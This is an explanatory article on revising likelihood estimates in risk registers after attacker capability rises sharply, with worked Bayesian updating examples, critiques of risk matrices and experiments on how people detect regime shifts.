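# Updating Likelihood Estimates in Risk Registers After a Sudden Jump in Attacker Capability

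## What a likelihood score means and how it goes out of date

A risk register is a list an organisation keeps of the risks it has identified. Each entry records how likely the risk is, how much harm it would do, who must deal with it (its owner) and what the organisation plans to do about it. Companies, charities, project teams and governments keep registers, mainly to compare unlike risks and decide which to deal with first. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same use for registers of cyber threats.

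The estimated likelihood of a deliberate attack can go out of date without anyone noticing, because assessors rely on past attacks, and past attackers used the tools available at the time. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms*. An estimate made in 2025 from the intrusions of 2023 and 2024 does not account for such a tool. It may be a stale estimate, meaning one based on conditions that no longer hold, even if no new incident has contradicted it.

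The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is a convenient example because the government publishes both the register's scores and its method. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and covers dangers as different as floods, pandemics, terrorism and cyber attacks. Each of its 95 entries belongs to a government department or other public body.

### The matrix and its five bands

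A risk matrix is a grid that places each risk by its likelihood and its impact. On the UK matrix, likelihood runs left to right and impact bottom to top, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Government departments judge impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results into one impact score. As a guide, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) equates an impact of 1 with one to eight deaths or costs in the millions of pounds, and an impact of 5 with more than 1,000 deaths or costs in the tens of billions.

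Each likelihood score stands for a likelihood band, a range of probabilities that the assessors treat as one value. The table lists the bands alongside the labels from a local version of the matrix, Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), and the standard phrases that British intelligence analysts use for probabilities.

| Score | Chance of the event | Local label | Intelligence phrase |
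|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | very low | remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | low | remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | medium | remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | high | highly unlikely |
| 5 | over 25% | very high | from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

Each band starts at about five times the probability of the one below it, so a risk with a score of 3 is roughly five times as likely as a risk with a score of 2. The government chose this kind of scale to fit very rare and fairly common events on one grid. The top band starts at only 25% because everything in the register is improbable by everyday standards.

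As the table shows, a score or label means little without its scale. An event with a 20% chance is "high" on Staffordshire's scale, "highly unlikely" on the one intelligence analysts use, and "negligible" on the University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale*, whose lowest category covers everything up to 25%.

### What the percentage refers to

The percentage attached to "cyber attack" in the UK register is the chance that one particular scenario happens at least once in a set period, not the chance of any cyber attack. The scenario is a "reasonable worst case", which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines as the worst plausible form of the risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely variations. The pandemic scenario is an illness that causes symptoms in up to half the population. In the scenario for an attack on the water supply, added in 2026, an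 intruder reaches a water company's control systems and releases destructive malware, so the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government gives this scenario a likelihood of 5–25%.

This explains why a register can rate a severe attack as unlikely while the news reports frequent intrusions. Computer Weekly reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026. The severe outcomes in the register remain rare. Most incidents are much milder than the scenario that the assessors scored, so a count of incidents cannot be used as that scenario's likelihood.

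Assessors also give each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside factors, such as world events, that could change the result. In the register's individual entries, lines extending from the plotted dot show this uncertainty, which can be large. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 likelihood of a widespread digital outage ranges from 1% to more than 25%, which covers three of the five bands.

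Confidence tends to be lowest for attacks. The UK Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The resulting report, *Building resilience*, concludes that assessors can be fairly confident about risks with a long and reliable history, such as flooding, but that confidence about malicious risks is "limited as the landscape changes very fast". It also cautions that, even for natural hazards, historical frequencies become less accurate when conditions change, as the climate has.

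### Two years for attacks, five for everything else

The period a likelihood score covers matters as much as the percentage. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), assessors estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, but of malicious risks over the next two, because malicious threats "can change much more quickly". A five-year forecast of what criminals or hostile states will be able to do would be mostly guesswork.

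Two risks in the same column need not be equally likely in any given year, because their scores may cover different periods. The National Audit Office notes that in 2025 the government put severe space weather at 5–25% over five years. The 2025 register places cyber attacks on infrastructure in the same 5–25% band, but over two years. If the chance is the same every year, the space weather figure works out at about 1–6% a year and the cyber figure at about 2.5–13%, which is more than twice as high at both ends. The yearly ranges overlap, however, so the scores don't show which event is more likely in any one year.

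Scores can also differ between editions because the time period has changed. The 2020 register applied the same percentage bands to a single year rather than two. A threat with a steady 3% chance per year would have scored 3 then, but it scores 4 over two years because its chance of happening at least once rises to 5.9%, even if nothing about the attackers has changed. Anyone looking for the effect of new technology in a series of old scores has to rule out such changes first.

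### Three judgements in one number

A department can start from records and models when it estimates the likelihood of a flood, but for an attack the assessors weigh malicious actors' intent, their capability, and the vulnerability of the likely targets. They combine these into one percentage so that attacks and natural hazards can appear on the same matrix. The published method contains no formula or weights for this step, and the matrix shows only the final percentage.

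A single likelihood score combines how often attackers try with how likely each attempt is to succeed, so it doesn't show which of the two has changed. Suppose attackers make 20 serious attempts on a type of target in two years, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster in the scenario. The chance of at least one disaster in that period is then about 2%. It rises to about 3.9% if better tools double the chance of success per attempt, or if the tools stay the same and attackers try twice as often. The two cases call for different responses. Better tools may call for faster repair of software flaws, while more frequent attempts may call for deterrence or policing.

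Other parts of government keep the judgements separate. The UK government's *Risk assessment workshop* includes a worked example, based on a NIST template, of an adversary planting malware in satellite software through the supply chain. The assessor rates capability and intent as moderate and targeting as high, and separately rates the likelihood that anyone starts such an attack as low. The ratings are coarse, but they let a reviewer who learns of a new attack tool see which rating to revisit, which a single percentage does not.

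### What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is a rise in what attackers can do that is large and fast compared with the interval between reviews of the register. A register reviewed every two years can keep up if attackers double their abilities over ten years, but the same doubling within three months may leave every entry for a malicious risk wrong until the next review. The last three editions of the UK register appeared in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026, roughly a year and a half apart, whereas the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), a joint warning from cyber agencies in five allied countries, puts the lifetime of cyber risk assumptions at "months, not years". The government now allows reassessment of individual risks between editions. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended a similar approach, with review dates that depend on how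 sensitive each risk is to technological and social change.

Several other developments can raise the likelihood of an attack, and it is easy to confuse them with a capability jump.

A likelihood score can also go out of date when an attacker's intent changes. If a state that could already disable a water company decides to do so during a crisis, the event becomes more likely even though the state has learned nothing new. This is particularly relevant to infrastructure. Computer Weekly reported the NCSC's finding that hostile states were behind three-quarters of attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure over the past year, and for such attackers, political decisions may matter more than a new tool.

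Exposure can also grow even if attackers become no more capable. When a hospital connects more of its equipment to the internet, or a sector comes to depend on one supplier, the same attacker can reach more and do more damage. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government describes a society that has come to rely on technologies with known weaknesses. The global IT outage of July 2024, which was not caused by an attack, prompted one of the register's new entries.

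The hardest case to separate is a capability that exists but has not yet reached the attackers who matter for the entry, a delay called the diffusion lag. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that in November 2026 large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials took this as evidence that AI was transforming the search for flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them.

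That gap has at least two explanations. Attackers may not yet have the best tools, or may not have learned to use them, in which case the incidents are still to come. Or defenders may be closing flaws first, since the same AI systems find weaknesses for both sides, in which case target vulnerability falls while attacker capability rises. The low number of incidents is consistent with both explanations, but it doesn't justify leaving the score unchanged, because the score covers the next two years. The NCSC expects that attackers will probably be using AI-enabled capabilities by 2028, according to Computer Weekly. An estimate made in July 2026 runs until July 2028, so it should make some allowance for tools that attackers don't have today but will probably acquire by then.

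### Changes that a score conceals

Even when assessors notice a capability jump and revise their percentage, the published score may not change. Suppose they estimate a 1.1% chance of a destructive attack on a fuel network over two years, then raise it to 4.9% after a new tool is released. The estimate has more than quadrupled, but the score stays at 3 because both figures lie between 1% and 5%. If a much smaller revision later takes the estimate from 4.9% to 5.1%, the score rises to 4, and the risk appears to have jumped a whole category to a reader who compares the two editions. The top band is coarser still, because a threat that goes from 26% to 90% keeps its score of 5.

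Averaging can also hide a rise in the likelihood of one scenario. To protect sensitive information, the government combines some risks into a single point on the matrix, placed at the average of their scores. It does this for cyber attacks on infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attacks on infrastructure* (2023) lists nine scenarios behind that point, including attacks on gas supply, civil nuclear sites, hospitals, transport and a retail bank. If a new tool raised one scenario's likelihood score by two and the other eight stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.22, which is usually not enough to move the point into the next column.

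The Royal Academy of Engineering responded to the weakness of likelihood estimates by proposing a matrix that plots impact against preparedness and gives less weight to probability. This makes some sense for attacks, whose probabilities are the least reliable. But an organisation that is unprepared for ten risks and can afford to fix three still needs some view of which are more likely, and the Academy's reviewers kept a role for likelihood where an organisation cannot quickly scale up its response. The 2026 register keeps the likelihood axis. A more modest remedy is to record the percentage and the reasons for it beside the score, since UK assessors already produce a percentage before converting it into a band.

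Evidence for a revised percentage can come from three sources. Records of past incidents supply a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable cases, but they describe attackers as they were before the jump. Experts can account for a new tool before it has caused any harm, but their answers depend heavily on which experts the assessor asks and how. Red-team tests, which are authorised attacks on real or simulated systems, directly measure what an attacker could now achieve, but not how many attackers will try.

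## What probability theory says about updating after a break

Probability theory gives an assessor a formula that links attacks to a percentage likelihood and a rule for revising that likelihood when new evidence arrives. The standard rule responds slowly after a break, which is a change in the underlying rate of events, because most of the record still dates from before the change. Statisticians have several ways to speed up the response, but all of them require a judgement that cannot be made from the incident record alone.

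### From attempts to a two-year chance

The yearly rate of harmful events is the attempt rate (how many attacks of a given kind a target faces in a year) times the success probability (the chance that one attempt causes the harm named in the register). If a firm faces one serious attempt a year to destroy its systems, and 1% of such attempts succeed, the rate is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 destructive intrusions a year.

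If events occur at a constant yearly rate r and are independent, so that one intrusion makes another neither more nor less likely, the likelihood of at least one event over T years is 1 − exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. To derive this, we can divide the T years into a large number n of short intervals. The chance of an event in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance that all n intervals pass without one is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one event.

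Suppose 100 similar firms recorded 10 destructive intrusions in ten years, which is 10 in 1,000 firm-years, or a rate of 0.01 per firm-year. Any one firm's chance of an intrusion in the next two years is 1 − exp(−0.02), or 2.0%, which falls in the 1–5% band of the UK scale. The chance that at least one of the 100 firms suffers an intrusion in those two years is 86%, so the register's author has to specify whether the entry covers one firm or the whole group.

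Attackers then get a new tool. They make three times as many attempts, and each attempt is twice as likely to succeed. The rate becomes 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 a year, and the two-year chance becomes 11.3%, which is in the 5–25% band. If only the success probability had doubled, the two-year chance would have been 3.9% and the band would have stayed the same.

### Learning from incident counts

The assessor has to infer the new rate from incidents, usually by Gamma–Poisson updating. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events when they happen independently at a constant rate. The gamma distribution describes the assessor's uncertainty about that rate. Its two parameters are α, which works like a count of past events, and β, which works like the amount of past observation. The distribution's mean is α/β.

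Before the new data, the probability density of a rate r is proportional to r^(α−1) × exp(−βr). The probability of seeing y events in E firm-years is proportional to r^y × exp(−Er). Multiplying the two, as Bayes' theorem requires, gives another gamma distribution, with α + y in place of α and β + E in place of β. *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) gives the single-period version, which adds the new count to α and 1 to β.

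For the 100 firms, α is 10 and β is 1,000. Suppose the first year after the jump brings six incidents in 100 firm-years, the number expected at the new rate. Pooling all the data gives 16 incidents in 1,100 firm-years, a rate of 0.0145. The two-year chance of an incident is then 2.9%, which leaves the risk in the same band even though incidents have risen sixfold.

The pooled estimate is also too confident. The updated distribution puts 90% of its probability on two-year chances between 1.8% and 4.1%, all within the old band and far below the true 11.3%. If the group continues to have six incidents a year, the pooled estimate doesn't pass 5% until the end of the fifth year. By then, two full two-year assessment periods have passed with the wrong score. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one constant rate applies to all 1,100 firm-years, when the capability jump changed the rate.

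### Giving old incidents less weight

One remedy is to discount the old record by multiplying both its incident count and its exposure by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding the new data. *Sequential Bayesian Analysis of Multivariate Count Data* (2016) applies this rule at every time step. With a weight of one-tenth, the firms' 10 incidents in 1,000 firm-years count as 1 incident in 100 firm-years. Adding the new year gives 7 incidents in 200 firm-years, a rate of 0.035 and a two-year chance of 6.8%, which moves the risk up a band.

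| Weight on old record | Incidents per firm-years | Two-year chance | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 / 1,100 | 2.9% | 1–5% |
| 0.5 | 11 / 600 | 3.6% | 1–5% |
| 0.2 | 8 / 300 | 5.2% | 5–25% |
| 0.1 | 7 / 200 | 6.8% | 5–25% |
| 0 | 6 / 100 | 11.3% | 5–25% |

The assessor chooses the weight by judgement, but it need not be precise. Here the band changes at any weight below about 0.22, so the assessor only has to argue that a year of the old record is worth less than about a fifth of a year of the new one.

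Medical statisticians have the same problem when they add patients from an earlier trial to a new one. Their solution, the power prior, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For event counts, this is the same as multiplying the old count and exposure by that power. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the power as the share of the old patients that the new study effectively includes, and reports that the main criticism of the method is that the power is hard to choose. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating the analysis with several fixed powers, as the table above does with weights.

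Discounting leaves less data, so the estimate becomes less certain. With a weight of one-tenth, the 90% range for the two-year chance runs from 3.2% to 11.2%, which covers parts of two bands. A register that records confidence alongside likelihood should therefore show lower confidence after a jump, even as the score rises.

An analyst can also discount older data by the same factor every year. Harvey and Fernandes showed in 1989 that forecasts made this way are exponentially weighted moving averages, as *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) recounts. With a long-run yearly weight of 0.8, the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards each new year's rate, and for the 100 firms it would pass 5% after two years instead of five. A much lower permanent weight would react faster but produce false alarms. At 0.1, three incidents in one year would move the firms into the higher band,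 and the chance of three or more is 8% in any year when nothing has changed.

It makes more sense to lower the weight only when there is a reason to. Chen, Irie and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data*, modelled how visitors moved around the Fox News website in half-minute steps. They note that analysts can set a lower discount factor when they expect larger changes. The owner of a cyber risk could lower the weight when a new attack tool comes out, then return it to near 1.

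Discounting alone does not raise the estimate, however. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a lower discount factor widens the uncertainty about the rate but leaves its expected value unchanged. The firms' old record gives a rate of 0.01 whether it counts as 10 incidents in 1,000 firm-years or 1 in 100, but the estimate will respond more strongly to new incidents if the record counts as 1 in 100.

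### Estimating whether a break has happened

An analyst can treat the break itself as uncertain instead of choosing a weight. Adams and MacKay (2007) do this in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* by tracking the "run length", the time since the last break. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and after a break the new rate is independent of the old one. The analyst assigns a probability to every possible run length, updates these probabilities with each observation, and averages the resulting forecasts. In the simplest version, the chance of a break is the same at every step.

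Comparing two hypotheses shows why this can respond so much faster than pooling. The chance of exactly six incidents in 100 firm-years is 0.05% at the old rate and 16% at the new rate, about 314 times higher. After seeing six incidents, an assessor who gave a jump to the new rate only a 1% probability at the start of the year should now give it 76%. Weighting the two-year chances (11.3% at the new rate and 2.0% at the old) by these updated probabilities gives 9.1%, well inside the higher band.

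The factor of 314 is the largest that six incidents could give, because 0.06 is the rate that fits them best. An assessor who had no particular new rate in mind should use a smaller factor. The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent. If one compromised software supplier let the attackers into all six firms, the evidence is closer to one event than to six, and one event is the yearly average under the old rate.

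Researchers often test change-point methods on British coal-mining accidents that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) finds that the rate fell from about three such disasters a year to about one, at a break it links to the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887. The estimates were very unstable when the method used only the data available at the time, but settled on that break when it could also use 25 to 30 years of later data. A register's owner can't wait that long, but needs to know the current rate more than the exact date of the break. The owner of a cyber risk may also know when a powerful tool came out, and can assign a higher probability to a break around then.

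The change may have been gradual. *Approximate simulation-free Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint models with dependence within segments* (2010) analyses the same accidents and concludes that a model with gradual changes is also defensible. Attack rates may also rise gradually, as a tool spreads from a few skilled groups to many others. Yearly discounting suits that pattern better than a model with a single sharp break. *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021) combines discounting with change points, so an analyst does not have to choose between them in advance.

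### Before the first new incident

All of these methods need new incidents to raise the estimate. When a new capability exists but has caused no recorded harm, the assessor can instead weight the two possible futures. Let q be the probability that the relevant attackers obtain the capability within the two-year window. The firm's chance of a destructive intrusion is then

(1 − q) × 2.0% + q × 11.3%.

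This reaches 5% when q is 3.0/9.3, or about 32%. An assessor who thinks the attackers have a 50% chance of obtaining the tool should put the likelihood at 6.6% and move the risk up a band before anything has happened. If expert estimates of q range from 20% to 50%, the result ranges from 3.8% to 6.6%, and the entry should show both bands.

The 32% threshold applies only if the attackers who obtain the capability have it for the whole period. If they would get it only after one year, the chance given that they get it is 1 − exp(−0.01 − 0.06), or 6.8%, and q has to exceed 63% before the band changes. If they are certain to get it but have it only for the last seven months, the band does not change. The diffusion lag can therefore matter as much as the size of the jump.

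A quiet period is some evidence that attackers are not yet using the tool. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that they are already using it, and the 100 firms then go six months without an incident. That would be about twelve times less likely at the new rate than at the old one, so the assessor should lower the estimate to about 8%. But a single firm that looks only at its own six quiet months should lower it only to 49%. Even the whole group's record is weak evidence about whether attackers will obtain the tool later in the window.

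The value of q has to come from experts or tests, not from the incident record. Bayesian networks extend the same weighting to many linked uncertainties.

### What a matrix does to the revised estimate

The result of these calculations usually ends up on a risk matrix, which can introduce errors of its own. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, identifies four limitations:

- Poor resolution: a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%, and can give the same rating to very different risks.
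- Wrong rankings: a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one.
- Poor guidance on spending: the categories are not enough to show which protective measures would reduce risk most.
- Subjective inputs and outputs: two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

A matrix can easily misrank risks near the edge of a band. Suppose one attack has a 5.1% chance of causing a £110 million loss and another has a 4.9% chance of causing a £900 million loss. If the matrix has a likelihood boundary at 5% and a single impact band from £100 million to £1 billion, the first attack gets the higher rating, although its expected loss is about an eighth of the second's. Cox finds that a matrix can do worse than random ranking when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common.

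*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that part of the problem is geometric. If risk means probability times impact, risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so no set of cells can follow that curve exactly. Cox therefore sets three weaker requirements. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom category. A small increase in probability and impact should not move a risk directly from the bottom category to the top. Equal risks should receive equal ratings, at least at the two extremes.

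Even Cox's modest conditions require every cell in the lowest likelihood band to be in the bottom category, whatever its impact, and allow no cell in the second-lowest band to be in the top category. If an attack's two-year chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, it moves from the first UK band to the second. On a matrix that meets these conditions, it could not be in the top category even if it would cause a national catastrophe. The theorem covers only matrices meant to represent probability times impact.

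Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with risk matrices and would replace them with fully quantitative methods. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix for public warnings but derives the warning levels from probabilistic forecasts. A register's owner can similarly update the rate first and look up the band last.

### Attackers who choose their targets

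The analysis so far assumes that an assessor can estimate the attempt rate and then hold it fixed. Terrorism analysts have argued for years about whether this is legitimate. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of probabilities in a common formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, and Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that the formula is unsuitable for intelligent attackers.

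The argument begins with the premise that attackers choose their targets partly by looking at the defences. An attacker may pick one target because another is better defended, whereas stronger buildings in one city do not make an earthquake more likely to strike the next.

The next premise is that attackers may know things the defender does not. They can study a target before committing to an attack, and they may learn which attacks the defender considers most likely. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the ranking and always picks the one in the middle. The attacks ranked highest then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead always picks the top one, any ranking will prove correct, even a random one.

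These premises imply that the probability of an attack depends on the attacker's information and way of deciding, neither of which appears in the formula. Finally, Brown and Cox show that a defender who relies on a fixed probability can choose the wrong defence. In their example, attack plans A and B have a 30% and a 60% chance of success, and a successful attack kills one million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both.

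On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work. In that case, there is a 60% chance that B will work and the attacker will use it. Otherwise the attacker will try A. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000. If the attacker's research is less informative, B remains the attacker's best choice whatever the result, and the defender should still concentrate on B.

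Brown and Cox conclude that the defender should consider every attack probability consistent with what is known and choose the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. Cox proposes predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

Another of their examples is especially relevant to capability jumps. In an invented record of past attacks, type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%, because elite attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the type B ones. Within each group, B succeeded more often than A: 91% against 50% for elite attackers, and 10% against 5% for ordinary ones. If a new tool gave ordinary attackers elite skills, type B would become the more dangerous attack, despite its lower overall success rate in the record. The 91% comes from only 11 attempts, but the general problem is real.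 A success rate from past incidents partly reflects the attackers' skill, which a new tool can change.

Ezell and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of the objection, raised in 2008 by a National Research Council committee that reviewed the US government's bioterrorism assessment. The committee concluded, in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, that probabilistic event trees alone were insufficient to model terrorism threats. Ezell and colleagues reply that every probability, whether of an attack or an earthquake, depends on what the assessor currently knows. An assessor can therefore estimate the probabilities from present defences and the attackers' present aims and abilities, then reassess them when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers the revised figure beside the original one, because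 it is hard to tell whether attackers have noticed a new defence.

They add that governments already act on uncertain intelligence, and that describing likelihood in words can hide large disagreements. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, respond that reassessment cannot make up for information the defender lacks. They answer the complaint that their examples are too simple by saying that one counterexample refutes a general claim. That is true, but a counterexample does not show how often fixed probabilities mislead or how much harm results. In their two-plan example, the better defence saves about 7% more lives, and only if the attacker's research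 is highly informative.

How much the objection matters for a register depends on what the entry covers. If attackers switch targets among the 100 firms, the total for the group may hardly change, while each firm's likelihood can change a lot. The objection also affects how an assessor estimates a jump. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success passes a certain level. When a new tool raises success rates, more targets pass that level, so the number of attempts also rises. An assessor who doubled the success probability for the 100 firms but left the attempt rate unchanged would estimate 3.9%, when the true figure was 11.3%.

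### When defenders have the same tools

The same formula shows how far defenders' use of AI can offset a jump. If attempts on the 100 firms triple but faster repairs halve the original success probability, the rate is 3 × 0.005 = 0.015. The two-year chance is then 3.0%, which is still in the 1–5% band. With three times as many attempts, the firms stay in that band only if they bring the success probability at least 15% below its level before the jump.

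The order of events matters too. Suppose attackers have the full advantage for six months, at a rate of 0.06 intrusions per firm per year, before repairs cut the rate to 0.015 for the remaining eighteen months. The expected number of intrusions per firm over the two years is then 0.03 + 0.0225 = 0.0525. This gives a 5.1% chance of at least one intrusion, so the six-month delay in repairs is just enough to move the risk into the higher band.

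Defenders will not all benefit equally. If 70 of the firms make the repairs and 30 do not, the likelihood is 3.0% for a repaired firm and 11.3% for an unrepaired one. Using the average of about 5.5% for every firm would put all 100 in the 5–25% band, although the 70 repaired firms belong in the band below.

That calculation assumes that every firm faces three attempts a year. If the attackers notice which firms are slow and direct all 300 yearly attempts at those 30, each slow firm faces ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success. Its two-year likelihood rises to 33%, in the top band, even though the attackers' tools have not improved further.

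## Experiments on how people revise estimates when conditions change

A risk owner who doesn't use a formula has to judge whether recent events still fit the old likelihood. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1960s by showing people a stream of data and, without telling them, changing the process that produces it. Researchers use probability theory to calculate the correct answer, then measure how far each person's answer is from it. In the early experiments, people usually revised their estimates in the right direction, but by too little in some experiments and too much in others.

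### Draws from two urns

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, set out to explain the conflict. In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw red and blue balls. The computer started with a mostly red urn, and before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each of ten draws, the participants gave the probability that the switch had already happened. In a risk register, the red urn would be the old attack rate, the blue urn the rate after a capability jump, and a blue ball an incident of a type that becomes more common after the jump.

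The researchers varied how stable the setting was and how clear its signals were. The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. In the clearest version, 90% of the balls in each urn had that urn's main colour, and in the noisiest only 60% did. These figures stayed on the screen throughout, so participants had everything they needed to work out the answer.

The figures make a large difference. Suppose the first ball is blue. If the chance of a switch is 2% and the urns are 60% one colour, the probability that the computer has switched is only 3%. If the chance of a switch is 20% and the urns are 90% one colour, it is 69%.

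Participants adjusted far too little to these differences in stability and clarity. In the most unstable setting with the clearest signals, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23.1 percentage points but raised it by only 11.6. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, it should have raised the estimate by 5.6 points but raised it by only 2.2. The shortfall in percentage points was much larger in the unstable setting, as Massey and Wu had predicted, but it was slightly smaller as a proportion of the correct change, so these two comparisons alone only weakly support that prediction. Participants reacted too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of stability and clarity.

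The next experiment is more convincing. The researchers gave 32 undergraduates sequences of six balls, chosen so that the correct final answers were about 40%, 50% and 60% in every setting. Participants' answers tended to be too high in stable settings with noisy signals and too low in unstable settings with clear ones. For 29 of the 32, most comparisons between settings went in the predicted direction. The correct answers were all near the middle of the scale, so having more room to err in one direction than the other can't explain the pattern.

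In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have begun to predict blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy setting, they began to predict blue when the probability of a switch was on average only 11%. In the most unstable and clear setting, they waited until it was 90%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

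On the whole, people were therefore too cautious when they gave probabilities and too quick to change when they made choices. Massey and Wu suggest that people giving probabilities start from their previous estimate and adjust it too little, whereas a choice between two colours allows no small adjustments. A five-band register resembles both tasks, because its owner can adjust the underlying percentage slightly but can change the score only by a whole band. The experiments did not test such a scale, so they don't show which error it would encourage.

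### System neglect

Massey and Wu call their explanation "system neglect". People respond mainly to the latest signal, because it is more vivid, and too little to the system that produced it, meaning how often the process changes and how reliable its signals are. Someone who reacts in much the same way in every system will overreact to signals that mean little and underreact to signals that mean a lot.

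The researchers estimated the size of the effect by fitting a modified version of the correct formula to answers from the first experiment. Participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%, so they treated a switch as about three times as likely in the second case when it was actually ten times as likely. They also misjudged how much each ball revealed. A blue ball from the clearest urns is nine times as likely after a switch as before it, but participants treated it as about 5.6 times as likely. For the noisiest urns, the correct ratio is 1.5, but they behaved as if it were 2.1.

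System neglect implies that the owner of several risks will treat stable and fast-changing ones too much alike. It does not predict whether people will underreact or overreact overall. The experiments found the most underreaction when signals were clear and the setting was unstable. A convincing test of a new attack tool, at a time when tools are improving quickly, fits those conditions. A single intrusion at such a time is a noisier signal, and system neglect makes no firm prediction about how people will react to it.

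A risk owner who revises a probability only half as far as the evidence warrants can leave the score unchanged. For each of the 100 firms in the earlier example, a 50% probability that attackers will have the new tool gives a likelihood of 6.6% and a score of 4. If the owner raises that probability from zero to only 25%, the likelihood is 4.3% and the score stays at 3.

Massey and Wu advise decision-makers to put more effort into studying how stable their environment is and how reliable its signals are. A risk owner could do this by recording, before the next incident, how often attackers' abilities have changed sharply and how much more common such an incident would be after a change. The experiments did not test whether recording these figures helps, but they do show that having the right figures on screen is not enough to make people's estimates accurate.

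### Forecasting a series whose level shifts

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found a similar pattern when people forecast a series of numbers. Two kinds of random shock affected the series: temporary shocks, which lasted for one period, and permanent shocks, which moved its level for good. The best forecast is the previous forecast plus a fraction of the latest error. If c is the size of the permanent shocks and n the size of the temporary ones, the best fraction is

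2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n².

The fraction is zero when there are no permanent shocks, because every surprise is noise. When permanent shocks are four times as large as temporary ones, W is 16 and the fraction is 0.94, so the forecaster should move almost all the way to the latest value.

The original experiment had 43 students in each of these two conditions. In *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated both conditions online with 135 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 139 at the University of Michigan. The table gives the fraction of their latest error by which people adjusted their next forecast.

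| Series | Best fraction | Original | Dallas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All three groups overreacted to noise in the stable series and reacted too little in the unstable one. The two replications make it unlikely that the result was a fluke of one group of students, although their participants came somewhat closer to the correct fractions than those in the original study.

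Kremer and colleagues also found that misjudgement harmed forecasts more in stable series than in unstable ones. This may not apply to security risks. Participants were paid for accuracy, so an error reduced their pay equally whether the forecast was too high or too low, whereas an organisation may lose far more by missing a jump in attacks than by preparing for one that doesn't happen.

### Changes that come without warning

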